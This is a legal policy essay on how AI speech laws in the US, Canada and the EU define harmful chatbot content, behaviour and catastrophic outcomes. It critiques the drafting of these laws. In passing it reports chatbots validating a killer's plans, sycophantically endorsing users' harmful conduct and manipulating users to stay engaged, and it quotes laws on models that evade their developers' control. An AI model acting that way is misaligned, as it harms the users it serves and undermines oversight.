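In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that the disputed terms were too vague. Federal law forbids giving "material support", including "training" and "expert advice or assistance", to designated foreign terrorist groups. The plaintiffs wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party to use international law to settle disputes peacefully, and complained that they couldn't tell whether this was legal. The Court held that the law clearly prohibited it, because Congress had defined training as instruction in a specific skill, as opposed to general knowledge, and their lessons fitted that definition. Chief Justice Roberts contrasted such terms with "annoying" and "indecent", which had called for "wholly subjective judgments without statutory definitions, narrowing context, or settled legal meanings". Justice Breyer, dissenting, agreed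 that the law was clear enough but objected that it made peaceful advocacy a crime.

Roberts's phrase can serve as a checklist for AI rules. "Harmful content" means almost nothing by itself, but Canada's Bill C-34 defines it using seven categories. "True threat" has a settled meaning in American law, and a legislature that borrows the term will probably also get the awareness requirement from *Counterman*. "Imminent danger" has a definite meaning in workplace safety law, where inspectors apply it to physical hazards such as unsupported trenches. That meaning doesn't fit a chatbot's reply, so a drafter who uses the phrase in an AI statute has to define it again.

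### Clear and still too broad

In 1999 Congress passed a law to stop "crush videos", in which women slowly crush small animals to death for a sexual audience. The law made it a crime to create, sell or possess, for commercial gain, any depiction in which someone intentionally maimed, mutilated, tortured, wounded or killed a living animal, if harming the animal that way was illegal where the depiction was created, sold or possessed. Robert Stevens received a 37-month sentence for selling videos of dogfights.

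In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court voted eight to one to strike down a federal statute on depictions of animal cruelty. The statute's terms "wounded" and "killed" were clear, but neither requires cruelty, so the law reached ordinary hunting videos. Because hunting is illegal in Washington, D.C., a shop there would have committed a federal crime by selling a film of a legal deer hunt in another state. The statute exempted depictions with several kinds of "serious" value, including religious, political, scientific and artistic value, but most hunting videos are entertainment. The government promised to prosecute only extreme cruelty, but the Court refused to uphold the statute on the basis of that promise.

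The Court also refused to let the government create a new category of unprotected speech by weighing the speech's value against its harm. A state therefore couldn't remove protection from "dangerous AI content" just by deciding that it does more harm than good. Congress passed a much narrower law within the year, aimed at obscene crush videos, and a federal appeals court later upheld it.

The hypothetical rule "No AI system may output a threat to kill a named person" is also clear but too broad. A chatbot that obeyed it could not tell a law student what the defendant in *Watts* said about President Johnson, or help a woman list her ex-husband's threatening messages for a protection order. The drafter should exempt threats that the chatbot merely quotes or portrays, but this would make the rule less clear, because somebody would have to decide whether a menacing paragraph is a scene from a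 novel or a threat the user plans to deliver.

### The Canadian and European tests

Section 1 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms allows limits on rights if they are "prescribed by law" and demonstrably justified. The Supreme Court of Canada has made the first requirement easy to meet. In *Irwin Toy* (1989), a case about Quebec's ban on advertising to children, it asked only for "an intelligible standard" that judges could apply. In *R. v. Nova Scotia Pharmaceutical Society* (1992), it accepted a criminal ban on agreements that lessen competition "unduly" because the wording gave lawyers enough basis for legal argument. The phrase "adequate measures" in Bill C-34 would very probably meet the "prescribed by law" requirement.

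Breadth causes more trouble in Canada, where courts consider it when the government tries to justify a limit on speech. In *R. v. Zundel* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down an offence of knowingly spreading false news likely to cause "injury or mischief to a public interest", which prosecutors had used against a Holocaust denier. Almost any controversial falsehood might injure some public interest. *Saskatchewan v. Whatcott* (2013) is more useful to a drafter because the judges edited the text. They kept a ban on publications that expose a group to hatred, which they interpreted as extreme feelings such as detestation, and cut the words "ridicules, belittles or otherwise affronts the dignity of".

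The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain and every EU member state, also requires that limits on expression be "prescribed by law". The European Court of Human Rights said in *Sunday Times v. United Kingdom* (1979) that people must be able to reasonably foresee the consequences of their actions, with legal advice if necessary. It accepted that too much certainty can make a law rigid.

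Laws sometimes fail this test. English magistrates ordered two hunt saboteurs to be "of good behaviour", which meant avoiding whatever most of their fellow citizens would consider wrong. In *Hashman and Harrup v. United Kingdom* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights found that this gave them no real idea of what to avoid. In *Delfi v. Estonia* (2015), by contrast, it decided that a large commercial news portal with lawyers to advise it could have foreseen liability for its readers' unlawful comments, even though the Estonian law was general. The same wording can therefore be clear enough for a business but too vague for a private person. If a European AI law put duties on both a company and its users, it should define the users' duties more precisely.

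### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

The American demand for extra clarity assumes that a law restricts somebody's speech. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Salib, a law professor who also advises the Center for AI Safety, argues that limits on chatbot output don't, because nobody communicates anything when a chatbot answers. Developers build these systems to be able to say practically anything, including things the developers have never thought of or would reject. Salib compares a developer to a parent, whose child's remarks are not the parent's own. Users ask questions to get something other than their own thoughts. The software has no constitutional rights, and the company can't derive speech rights from it, because a company's speech rights come from those of the people in it.

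In *AI + 1A*, published by the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues from the rights of readers. In 1965 the Supreme Court relied on the recipient's rights to strike down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold concludes that if Americans may read a foreign adversary's magazine, they may read what a language model writes. He also cites *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Court refused to hold a bookseller liable for an obscene book without proof that he knew what was in it, because booksellers who feared liability would stock fewer books for everyone. He further argues that AI companies make editorial choices, as newspapers do, when they select training data and set guardrails.

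The two papers disagree less about readers' rights than their titles suggest. Salib accepts that people have a constitutional interest in hearing what a chatbot produces and in using it as a tool for their own writing, but thinks this interest gets weaker protection. The postcard case is a problem for Salib's view, because the court struck down the law even though the foreign publisher had no rights of its own to assert. Barthold's editorial argument fits a refusal or a house style that a company chose deliberately, but it works much less well as a defence of a bomb recipe that the company spent money trying to prevent.

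*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Character.AI case over a Florida teenager's suicide, did not settle whether a chatbot's output is speech. Judge Anne Conway let the company rely on its users' right to receive that output, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, and wrote that the company had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, traces her doubt to Justice Barrett, who had questioned whether a platform expresses anything when it leaves the choices to an AI. *The Listener's First Amendment* recounts that Conway let claims of defective design and failure to warn proceed, treating the app as a product for that purpose, and that the parties settled in January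 2026. No appeals court reviewed the ruling. The argument has since moved to a suit over the Florida State University shooting, in which a victim's widow disputes OpenAI's reliance on the First Amendment, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

Thayer, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, suggests that legislators can protect children without waiting for an answer. He advises them to avoid rules about content and to require user accounts, age checks, parental controls and transparency. A rule that applies to every chatbot, regardless of what it discusses, would probably face only intermediate scrutiny, which requires that the rule serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech and not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Thayer relies heavily on *Free Speech Coalition v.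 Paxton*, the 2025 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld age checks on pornography sites. The comparison is weak because those sites carry material that states may lawfully keep from children, and most chatbot conversations don't. He admits that a court might compare an age check to a ban on using social media.

Each position asks something different of the drafter.

| View of the output | Test a court would apply | What the wording has to do |
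|---|---|---|
| Protected speech (Barthold) | Strict scrutiny for limits on content, unless the output fits a category such as true threats | Define a narrow class of output and tie it to a serious harm that the state can prove |
| Not speech, though useful to listeners and speakers (Salib) | More lenient First Amendment tests, plus the ordinary vagueness rule | Give companies fair notice, with room for broader limits that apply before harm is close |
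| Undecided, with a rule on access instead of content (Thayer) | Probably intermediate scrutiny | Define "chatbot", "minor" and an acceptable age check, and leave harmful content undefined |

Even if courts fully accepted Salib's argument, a law against "troubling" output would not be allowed, because the vagueness doctrine comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process, which protects a company that sells lawnmowers as much as one that publishes newspapers. Courts apply the doctrine less strictly to businesses, however. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a case about a shop that sold pipes and rolling papers, the Supreme Court reasoned that businesses can be expected to look up the rules in advance, and that vague laws do less harm when the penalties are civil rather than criminal.

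The dispute also concerns only what the chatbot writes. What a human user types is his own expression under any theory, so a rule that makes a company cut off or report a user for a certain kind of message needs careful wording even if the chatbot's replies have no protection.

### AI laws in court

The fullest ruling on the wording of an AI speech law concerns California's AB 2839, which covered fake videos of politicians and other "materially deceptive" election content. The law let the government, or anyone who received such content, sue over it. It defined the content as audio or video that someone had intentionally created or altered so that it "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". The content also had to be "reasonably likely" to cause one of several harms, such as damaging a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or falsely undermining confidence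 in the result. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the law together with the satirical site The Babylon Bee and another humorist.

In *Kohls v. Bonta* (*Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2025), a judge of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest. He ruled that the law nevertheless failed strict scrutiny because it reached far beyond defamation and fraud. It punished content that might do harm as well as content that had done so, let almost anybody sue, and penalised fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one. It exempted satire only if it was labelled. The judge wrote that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke," and the required label was so large that it would often fill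 the screen.

The judge ruled separately on vagueness, citing *Grayned*. Whether a video harms a candidate's prospects depends on who watches it. A fake clip of a candidate calling for open borders might please her supporters and alienate other voters. When asked in court whether the law covered the Harris video, the most famous example, the state's lawyer took no position, which suggests that a parodist would have little chance of knowing what the law covers.

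The order also suggested narrower laws. California could restrict only falsehoods that actually cause voter interference, coercion or intimidation, or only false statements about when, where and how to vote. It could also let only the injured candidate sue. Each suggestion replaces a prediction with something a witness or document can establish.

That reasoning should worry anyone who wants to copy Bill C-34 into American law. The bill's definition of content that incites violence depends on whether the content is capable of leading to serious injury, which is also a forecast. The comparison isn't exact, because *Kohls* concerned political satire and people disagree less about what counts as a serious injury than about what loses votes. An American drafter would still do well to require that content be likely to lead to violence, rather than merely capable of it.

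A judge struck down a Hawaii law on similar grounds in January 2026. The law banned spreading deceptive media "in reckless disregard of the risk" of harming a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, 2026). Recklessness was a sufficient mental state for the Supreme Court in *Counterman*, but it couldn't make up for this law's minimal harm requirement. The judge objected that a speaker could break the law by disregarding a "speculative and unquantifiable" risk, without harming anyone.

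The most recent ruling of this kind concerns Montana's law. KPAX's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026) describes the law as a ban on AI content meant to deceive voters in the 60 days before an election, and MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) adds that negative advertisements with AI content must carry a disclaimer. A political committee had sent out flyers with photographs of candidates altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. On 16 September 2026, Judge Susan Watters stopped state officials from enforcing the law against the committee and its treasurer, Dan Bartel. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, she found that the law had a compelling purpose but was too broad for it and discriminated by content and viewpoint. The plaintiffs had also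 argued that the law was too vague, but the site's account of the order mentions no ruling on that argument. The order is preliminary and protects only the plaintiffs, so Montana can still enforce the law against others.

Two Minnesota laws remain in force for reasons largely unrelated to their wording. One bans "nudification" technology, meaning software that adds a realistic "intimate part" to a picture that did not show one. It took effect on 1 August 2026 and carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. Elon Musk's company xAI called it an overbroad, content-based ban on speech (Cortright, *xAI Argues Minnesota’s Ban on ‘Nudification’ Violates the First Amendment*, 2026). The state replied that it had drawn the law narrowly to curb sexual images of people who never consented (Reuters, *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban*, 2026).

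A federal judge refused to block the ban on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed to sue. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the judge also saw no irreparable harm and thought the public interest favoured the state "steeply", but did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the constitutional question. The company appealed the same day. It argues that the law is too broad, which makes sense because the central definition is unusually clear. Anyone can compare two pictures and see whether the second shows a body part that the first did not, though they cannot tell from the pictures whether the person shown agreed.

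The other law, from 2023, bans deepfakes meant to influence elections. In February 2026 a federal appeals court declined to suspend it because the legislator who challenged it had waited 16 months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). Neither law's survival in court is a reason for another state to copy its wording, because no judge has approved that wording.

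Better definitions would not have saved AB 2655, a companion California law that required large platforms to remove election deepfakes that users reported. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported that a judge struck it down in the same month as AB 2839. The judge relied on Section 230, the federal law that shields online services, and did not rule on the First Amendment.

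### Who decides what is harmful

The legal dispute over chatbot output is partly about trust in government. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, argued in a brief in *Garcia* that the judge had overlooked her ruling's implications for free speech and had broken with a long tradition of protecting new media. Supporters of constitutional protection fear that a power to punish "harmful" chatbot speech will pass to officials who consider their opponents' opinions harmful. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) warns that without this protection the government could ban chatbots that criticise the administration. Branum, who defended protection in an interview with Bloomberg Government, gave the example of a rule that chatbots may recognise only two genders. Barthold tells both conservatives and liberals to imagine the other side writing the rules.

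China's 2023 measures on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", and forbid inciting subversion of state power in the same list as promoting terrorism and violence. In the United States, President Trump ordered federal agencies in July 2025 to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. A condition on government purchases is far from a ban, but the order shows that American politicians also have some interest in controlling what chatbots say.

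People who favour regulation reply that doing nothing also harms people. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, argues that chatbots increasingly cause real harm and that their makers should answer for it. Salib's reply to the misuse argument is that the government would still face limits if full protection were removed. A ban on criticism of the president would still burden people who wanted to read that criticism, and a court would still have to review the ban. This is a fair answer, though a dissident might not want to depend on the more lenient test. Thayer's proposals avoid much of the problem because an official who checks users' ages doesn't need to judge anyone's opinions, but they would do nothing about an adult planning a murder.

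The strength of the misuse argument depends on the law's wording. An official who dislikes a chatbot's politics could use a ban on "harmful content" against it much more easily than a ban on "step-by-step instructions for making a nerve agent". Procedure matters too. In Montana, three of the candidates complained about the flyers, and the state's commissioner of political practices opened an investigation in April. By the court hearing in August, he had conceded that the flyers were protected satire, according to the committee's lawyers at HLLI, but the primary election was already over.

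## Choosing what to define: content, behaviour or outcome

Before addressing vagueness, a drafter has to decide what the definition will describe. A law can define content, such as text that incites violence, and require companies to keep it away from people. It can define behaviour, such as a chatbot posing as a doctor. Or it can define an outcome, such as more than 50 deaths, and require companies to guard against anything that might lead to it.

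Whether a law defines content, behaviour or outcome determines which facts count. Suppose a chatbot spends three weeks agreeing with a user who hates his former colleagues, and he then attacks two of them. Under a content rule, investigators would search the log for a reply that met the definition, and might find none. Under a behaviour rule, they could consider the three weeks of agreement as a whole. Under an outcome rule, they would count the victims and probably conclude that two were too few for the law to apply.

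### Content that incites violence

Canada's Bill C-34, the *Safe Social Media Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026), relies mainly on content. It lists seven categories of harmful content: intimate images shared without consent, material that sexually victimizes children, inducements to children to harm themselves, bullying of children, the fomenting of hatred, incitement to violence, and terrorist or violent extremist material. *The Bill C-34 Censorship Question* (Geist, 2026) points out that the bill expressly requires social media companies to take down only the first two. For the other five, companies must reduce the risk that users will see the content.

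Content incites violence, under the bill, if it meets three conditions:

1. It actively encourages someone to commit physical violence against a person or an act that damages property, or it actively threatens such an act.
2. In its context, it could cause a person to commit an act.
3. That act could cause serious bodily harm, endanger a life, or seriously disrupt an essential service, facility or system.

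The bill does not define "actively". The word probably excludes text that only describes violence or makes it look admirable, such as a history of the French Resistance. It is less clear how the word applies to a chatbot that answers "honestly, he deserves it" when a user wants to hit his boss, because readers will disagree about whether the reply encourages him or only sympathises. The word is harder to explain in front of "threatens", since a passive threat is difficult to imagine. Courts assume that every word in a statute has an effect, so a lawyer might argue that "actively" exempts hints, such as telling a shopkeeper what a shame it would be if the place burned down. A drafter could avoid that result by deleting the second "actively".

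The list of harms narrows the first condition considerably. Spraying paint on a wall damages property, but encouraging it rarely endangers a life. The first condition also limits what the list covers. A union leader who urges nurses to strike may seriously disrupt an essential service, but she has encouraged neither violence nor damage. However, the bill refers to "an act" that the content could cause, which need not be the act that the content encouraged. A post urging people to smash speed cameras might therefore qualify because it could lead someone to attack a police officer. Changing "an act" to "that act" would require the two acts to be the same.

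"Could" appears twice, while the bill's definition of hatred uses "likely". To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose one reader in a million would act on a certain post. If 100,000 people read it, the chance that at least one of them acts is about 10%, which is enough for "could" but not for "likely", if that means more probable than not. At about 700,000 readers the chance passes 50%, and the same post meets both tests. A chatbot's reply usually has one reader, so hardly any reply would meet a "likely" test unless the user was already close to violence. This is a good reason for Canada to prefer "could". "Likely" is safer in American courts, so an American drafter could instead apply it to the type of reply, by asking whether violence would be likely if the chatbot answered this way to everyone who sent it similar messages.

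The phrase "given the context in which it is communicated" protects a journalist who quotes a threat, and it also lets the definition cover the words "bring matches" in a conversation about a synagogue. It is almost the only protection for fiction and scholarship in the violence category. The terrorism category excludes content with a legitimate purpose, including journalism, education and art, and the category on child sexual material has a similar exclusion. The violence category has none, and a lawyer could argue that Parliament left it out on purpose. Anyone who copies the violence definition should also copy the exclusion from the terrorism category. Otherwise, what a novelist can do with a chatbot will depend on how a company interprets "context".

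Threats fit the definition badly. A threat harms its target mainly through fear, but the bill lists only physical dangers and disrupted services, so it may not cover a terrifying message that would not move anyone to violence. Department of Justice Canada notes that the Charter's guarantee of free expression does not protect threats of violence. Parliament can therefore restrict threats more freely than it can restrict encouragement, and it could define them separately by the fear they cause, as Britain did.

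The definition has no mental element, so it can apply to software. Other categories do mention purposes. An act of terrorism must have a political, religious or ideological purpose and an intention such as intimidating the public, but the purpose and intention are the attacker's, so the definition still works when a chatbot writes the text. The bill is harder to apply where it covers content that "aims to recruit" someone, because somebody would have to decide whose aim that is.

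The most serious omission is instructions. A chatbot can explain how to poison a husband without encouraging anyone to do it. The terrorism category covers instructing people and facilitating attacks, but only attacks with an ideological purpose, so a chatbot that gave instructions like those in *Hit Man* could fall outside both categories.

The omission affects the kind of case that alarms the public most. *Companion chatbots* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of bill AB 2023, reports that the suspect in the Florida State University shooting exchanged over 200 messages with ChatGPT and asked it when the student union was busiest. Answering that question is not active encouragement. The analysis also reports that court filings accuse ChatGPT of validating the Tumbler Ridge killer's violent ideas and helping to plan the massacre. Under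 Bill C-34, the validation might count as encouragement, but the help with planning would not unless the attack had an ideological purpose.

### Content that foments hatred

Under Bill C-34, content foments hatred if it meets two requirements. It must express detestation or vilification of a person or group on a ground listed in the Canadian Human Rights Act, such as race, religion, sex or disability, and it must be likely, in context, to foment detestation or vilification. Political opinion is not a listed ground, so a post wishing misery on every Conservative voter is not covered. It is unclear how the second requirement applies when a chatbot writes a vile joke about Muslims for a user who already detests them, since the joke may not foment any new hatred.

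Under section 2(3), a post does not count as vilifying anyone "solely because" it shows disdain or dislike, or because it "discredits, humiliates, hurts or offends". The clause closely follows the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *Whatcott*, which cut weaker words of this kind out of a provincial law. It states in ordinary language what the definition leaves out, which few statutes do. But "solely" means that a post can humiliate people and also vilify them, and readers still have to tell the two apart. For example, it is unclear whether "Members of that church are liars who prey on children" merely discredits the members or also vilifies them.

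The Conservatives' preferred wording, "intense and extreme", would raise the threshold without making it much clearer. Two people who disagree about whether a sentence vilifies anyone will probably also disagree about whether it is extreme. Worked examples in the statute or in guidance would help them more than adding adjectives to the definition.

The violence definition has no clause like section 2(3) and would benefit from one. A drafter might write that content does not incite violence solely because it is angry, describes violence, or approves of past violence.

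Geist writes that the hatred category is the most controversial, and that people see it as the most likely to catch lawful speech. He would still keep it in the bill. Jewish Canadians make up about 1% of the population but were the targets of more than 70% of the religiously motivated hate crimes that police recorded in 2025. He objects to the incentives, because a platform faces large penalties for doing too little about harmful content and no express penalty for removing too much. He also thinks the Commission could order a platform to remove a certain kind of content, though probably not an individual post.

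For social media companies, the duty does not require measures that "unreasonably or disproportionately limit users' expression". The corresponding section on chatbots has no such provision, so a chatbot company that is unsure about the sentence on the church has good reason to make its product refuse.

### Behaviour

Section 53 of Bill C-34 lists harmful behaviours that a chatbot's operator must guard against. One is posing as a human. Another is posing as a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional and giving advice that a user could reasonably be expected to rely on. A tester can check for both by asking a chatbot thousands of times, in different ways, whether it is a person or a psychiatrist, and counting the false answers.

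The section also covers "manipulative engagement techniques" that encourage an emotional attachment in a way that may lead the user to withdraw socially or lose touch with reality. A tester can't count these techniques until somebody lists them. A chatbot that says it missed the user may be manipulating him, or it may be playing the character he chose. The tester also can't tell from the log whether he then withdraws from his friends.

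The last behaviour on the list is encouraging self-harm, suicide or "acts that could cause death or serious bodily harm to an individual". This is in effect a rule about content, since a chatbot can encourage people only by producing words. Unlike the definition of inciting violence, it does not mention context, physical violence or active encouragement. Read literally, it covers a chatbot that suggests learning to ski. No regulator is likely to pursue that, but a company could comply with the definition of inciting violence and still breach this rule. The simplest fix would be to insert "violent" before "acts".

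California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, regulates a narrower group of products and gives their operators specific tasks. The statute, as copied in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 243*, 2025), defines a companion chatbot partly as one "capable of meeting a user's social needs", but no test exists for that capability. The Assembly committee notes that general-purpose products such as ChatGPT and Gemini can qualify, although the law exempts customer-service bots and video game characters.

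The duties are much clearer than the definition of who has them. An operator must maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and publish the details. The operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it is human. At least every three hours, the operator must remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. A person injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

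California legislators have since tried to define subtler behaviour. As amended in April 2026, AB 2023 described a chatbot as "sycophantic" if it validates a user's preferences or desires and the main purpose or effect is to optimize engagement. Researchers can measure validation. According to the committee, Cheng and colleagues found in *Science* that AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than answers from people did. But the bill restricted only "excessively sycophantic" replies to children, meaning those likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy or choice. The drafters took this wording from California's definition of manipulative screen design. Testers cannot tell from a transcript whether a reply meets that standard, but they could have measured one based on a comparison with human answers.

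An earlier bill, AB 1064, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or violence. Almost any language model can produce a harmful sentence if somebody tries hard enough, so a strict reading would have kept minors from using chatbots at all.

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the aim or effect of the technique is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Because an effect is enough, a regulator need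 not prove that the company intended to distort anyone's choices.

Nobody can know what one particular user would otherwise have decided, but a company can estimate this for a large group. It can have the chatbot plead with half its users not to log off, leave the other half alone, and compare how long they stay. Internet companies routinely run such experiments to increase engagement. A regulator that can see the results can therefore check, across thousands of users, a definition that depends on what they would otherwise have decided.

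| Wording | Law | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder every three hours to known minors | SB 243 | With a clock, though it is harder to prove what the operator knew about a user's age |
| Referral to a crisis service | SB 243 | With scripted messages, once somebody has decided which ones express suicidal thoughts |
| Posing as a human being | Bill C-34 | By asking the chatbot repeatedly and in many ways |
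| A decision users "would not have otherwise taken" | EU AI Act | With an experiment on a large group, but not for one user |
| "Manipulative engagement techniques" | Bill C-34 | Only after somebody lists the techniques |
| "Capable of meeting a user's social needs" | SB 243 | No agreed test |

### Outcomes in deaths and dollars

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act avoid describing harmful text almost entirely. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

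- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

New York adopted nearly the same definition as California after amending its law. When Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk reports that she signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill as introduced, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, had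 the same figures and three kinds of incident as California's law.

Both states exclude risks from information that is already publicly accessible in a substantially similar form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The New York text also excludes falls in share value, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists a similar exemption among the amendments to SB 53. Without such an exemption, news that cut a company's market value by $1 billion might have counted as a catastrophe.

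Legislators arrived at these exact figures by negotiation. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to the same committee. Before its amendments, New York's law used "critical harm", which a comparison published by Mondaq gives as 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. Even clear numbers are easy to misreport. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives California's threshold as 50 *or more* people and treats assistance with weapons as a separate kind of catastrophic risk instead of one way of causing mass casualties, while Mondaq's comparison leaves out the injured.

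A bigger difficulty is that the law applies to the *risk* of a disaster, while the numbers define only the disaster itself. A company has to estimate in advance how likely it is that more than 50 people will be hurt, and the statute does not specify how likely is too likely. Two experts could agree about what a catastrophe is and still disagree about whether the risk is "material", because one puts the chance at one in 100 and the other at one in 100,000. "Foreseeable" has the same problem, because a specialist in viruses foresees dangers that a software engineer doesn't. The Future of Privacy Forum calls the earlier New York wording, under which harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, a narrower standard. That wording would have been clearer, but if "probable" means more likely than not, it would have excluded nearly every risk that anyone takes seriously.

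"Expert-level assistance" is ambiguous because a graduate student in microbiology and a veteran of a state weapons programme know very different things. The exclusion for public information is also hard to apply. A model might collect 40 published facts, discard the wrong ones and put the rest in order. The finished plan may not be publicly available in any similar form, even though each fact is, and the sorting may be the help the attacker needed most.

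The murder clause brings back the mental element, because murder in California requires malice. Deciding whether a model's conduct would be murder if a human had done it means imagining a human with some state of mind, and the statute does not specify which one. New York's final text has a different flaw, which is that its definition of catastrophic risk is circular. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the definition's clause on evading control applies only if the model does so "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

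California's SB 53 instructs the state's Department of Technology to review each year who the law covers, aiming for definitions that are simple and that outsiders can verify. The law currently covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The instruction does not extend to the definition of catastrophic risk.

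The loose wording is tolerable because SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the capability thresholds they use, rather than banning those risks. It also excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith. In practice, a company defines "expert-level" when it writes its own thresholds. The drawback is that a cautious legal department will prefer thresholds that are hard to breach, because under the New York text a company can owe up to $1 million for a first failure to follow its own framework and up to $3 million for later ones.

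Outcome definitions also miss many harms. Because the harm must arise from a single incident, a chatbot that contributed to 60 separate suicides in a year would not meet the definition. Harm spread across many users may be very large. The Assembly committee cites OpenAI data suggesting that about 560,000 of the company's weekly users may show signs of psychosis or mania, though the data do not establish that the chatbot caused them. A shooting by someone who got ordinary advice from a chatbot fits none of the three kinds of incident the definition covers, however many people die.

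### Whether design rules avoid the problem

Rules about how products are built can still require a definition of harmful speech, though some people hope they will avoid the need for one. MediaPolicy.ca reported that the law professor Emily Laidlaw told the Commons committee that Bill C-34 should expressly require companies' safety plans to address addictive design, recommender systems and "content moderation processes". The last of these still involves deciding which content to moderate.

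Daphne Keller, who studies platform regulation at Stanford, argues that many laws presented as regulating design actually regulate speech. In *Regulating platform risk and design*, she describes testing this by asking a company's questions of a version of ChatGPT customised for such regulation. She told it she was planning to comply with the Kids Online Safety Act, then a bill before the US Congress, and asked, "What content do I need to prevent children from seeing?" It listed nine categories, including violent content, dangerous challenges and cyberbullying. American courts protect some of that material even for children. Keller adds that all nine categories include news, art and educational material that children have every right to see.

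Keller's experiment is weaker than it looks, because she assumed in her question that the bill required companies to block content. Her European test is more persuasive. She asked, without mentioning content, what a platform must do to reduce risks to civic discourse and public security under the EU's Digital Services Act. ChatGPT still recommended acting against "harmful content" and monitoring posts proactively, although EU law forbids governments to require general monitoring. Keller admits that the chatbot made mistakes, such as omitting that some duties apply only to platforms with more than 45 million EU users, and that it may have mixed up old and new drafts. But she argues that a hurried compliance officer could easily reach the same answers.

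Keller quotes the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which found that California's Age-Appropriate Design Code turned businesses into "censors for the state" by making them judge "content or proxies for content". She doesn't conclude that every design law is suspect, because rules on privacy, on letting rival services connect, and on appeals against wrongful takedowns regulate how platforms work without deciding what people may say.

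A rule concerns design rather than content if an inspector could check compliance from the company's records with the words of every conversation blacked out. SB 243's three-hour reminder and a ban on notifications at night pass this test. SB 243's protocol on suicide content fails it, as do AB 2023's rule on sycophancy and Bill C-34's rule on encouragement. A rule that fails can still be lawful and wise, but somebody has to define its words, and a drafter who pretends otherwise leaves that job to the company.

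Few of the rules that matter most for chatbots can avoid defining content, because producing words is nearly all a chatbot does. Time limits are an exception. In September 2026 Newsom signed bills that included limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The April version of AB 2023 would have limited children by default to one hour per conversation and two hours per day. The committee cites researchers who think that long exchanges can trap vulnerable users in "an echo chamber of one", in which chatbot and user reinforce each other's false beliefs. If they are right, a time limit weakens that process without the law having to define a delusion. But the limit is crude, because it would also cut off a child who had spent most of the hour working up the courage to mention abuse.

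### Matching the target to the harm

| Target | What can be checked | What remains a judgement | Harms it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content (Bill C-34's seven categories) | Whether the text urges or threatens an attack | "Actively", "context", "could cause", "vilification" | Threats, intimate images and other material that hurts someone as soon as it is seen |
| Behaviour (section 53, SB 243, EU AI Act) | False claims to be human, referrals, timed reminders | "Manipulative", "social needs", "appreciably impairing" | Harm that builds up over many messages, such as dependence or encouragement of suicide |
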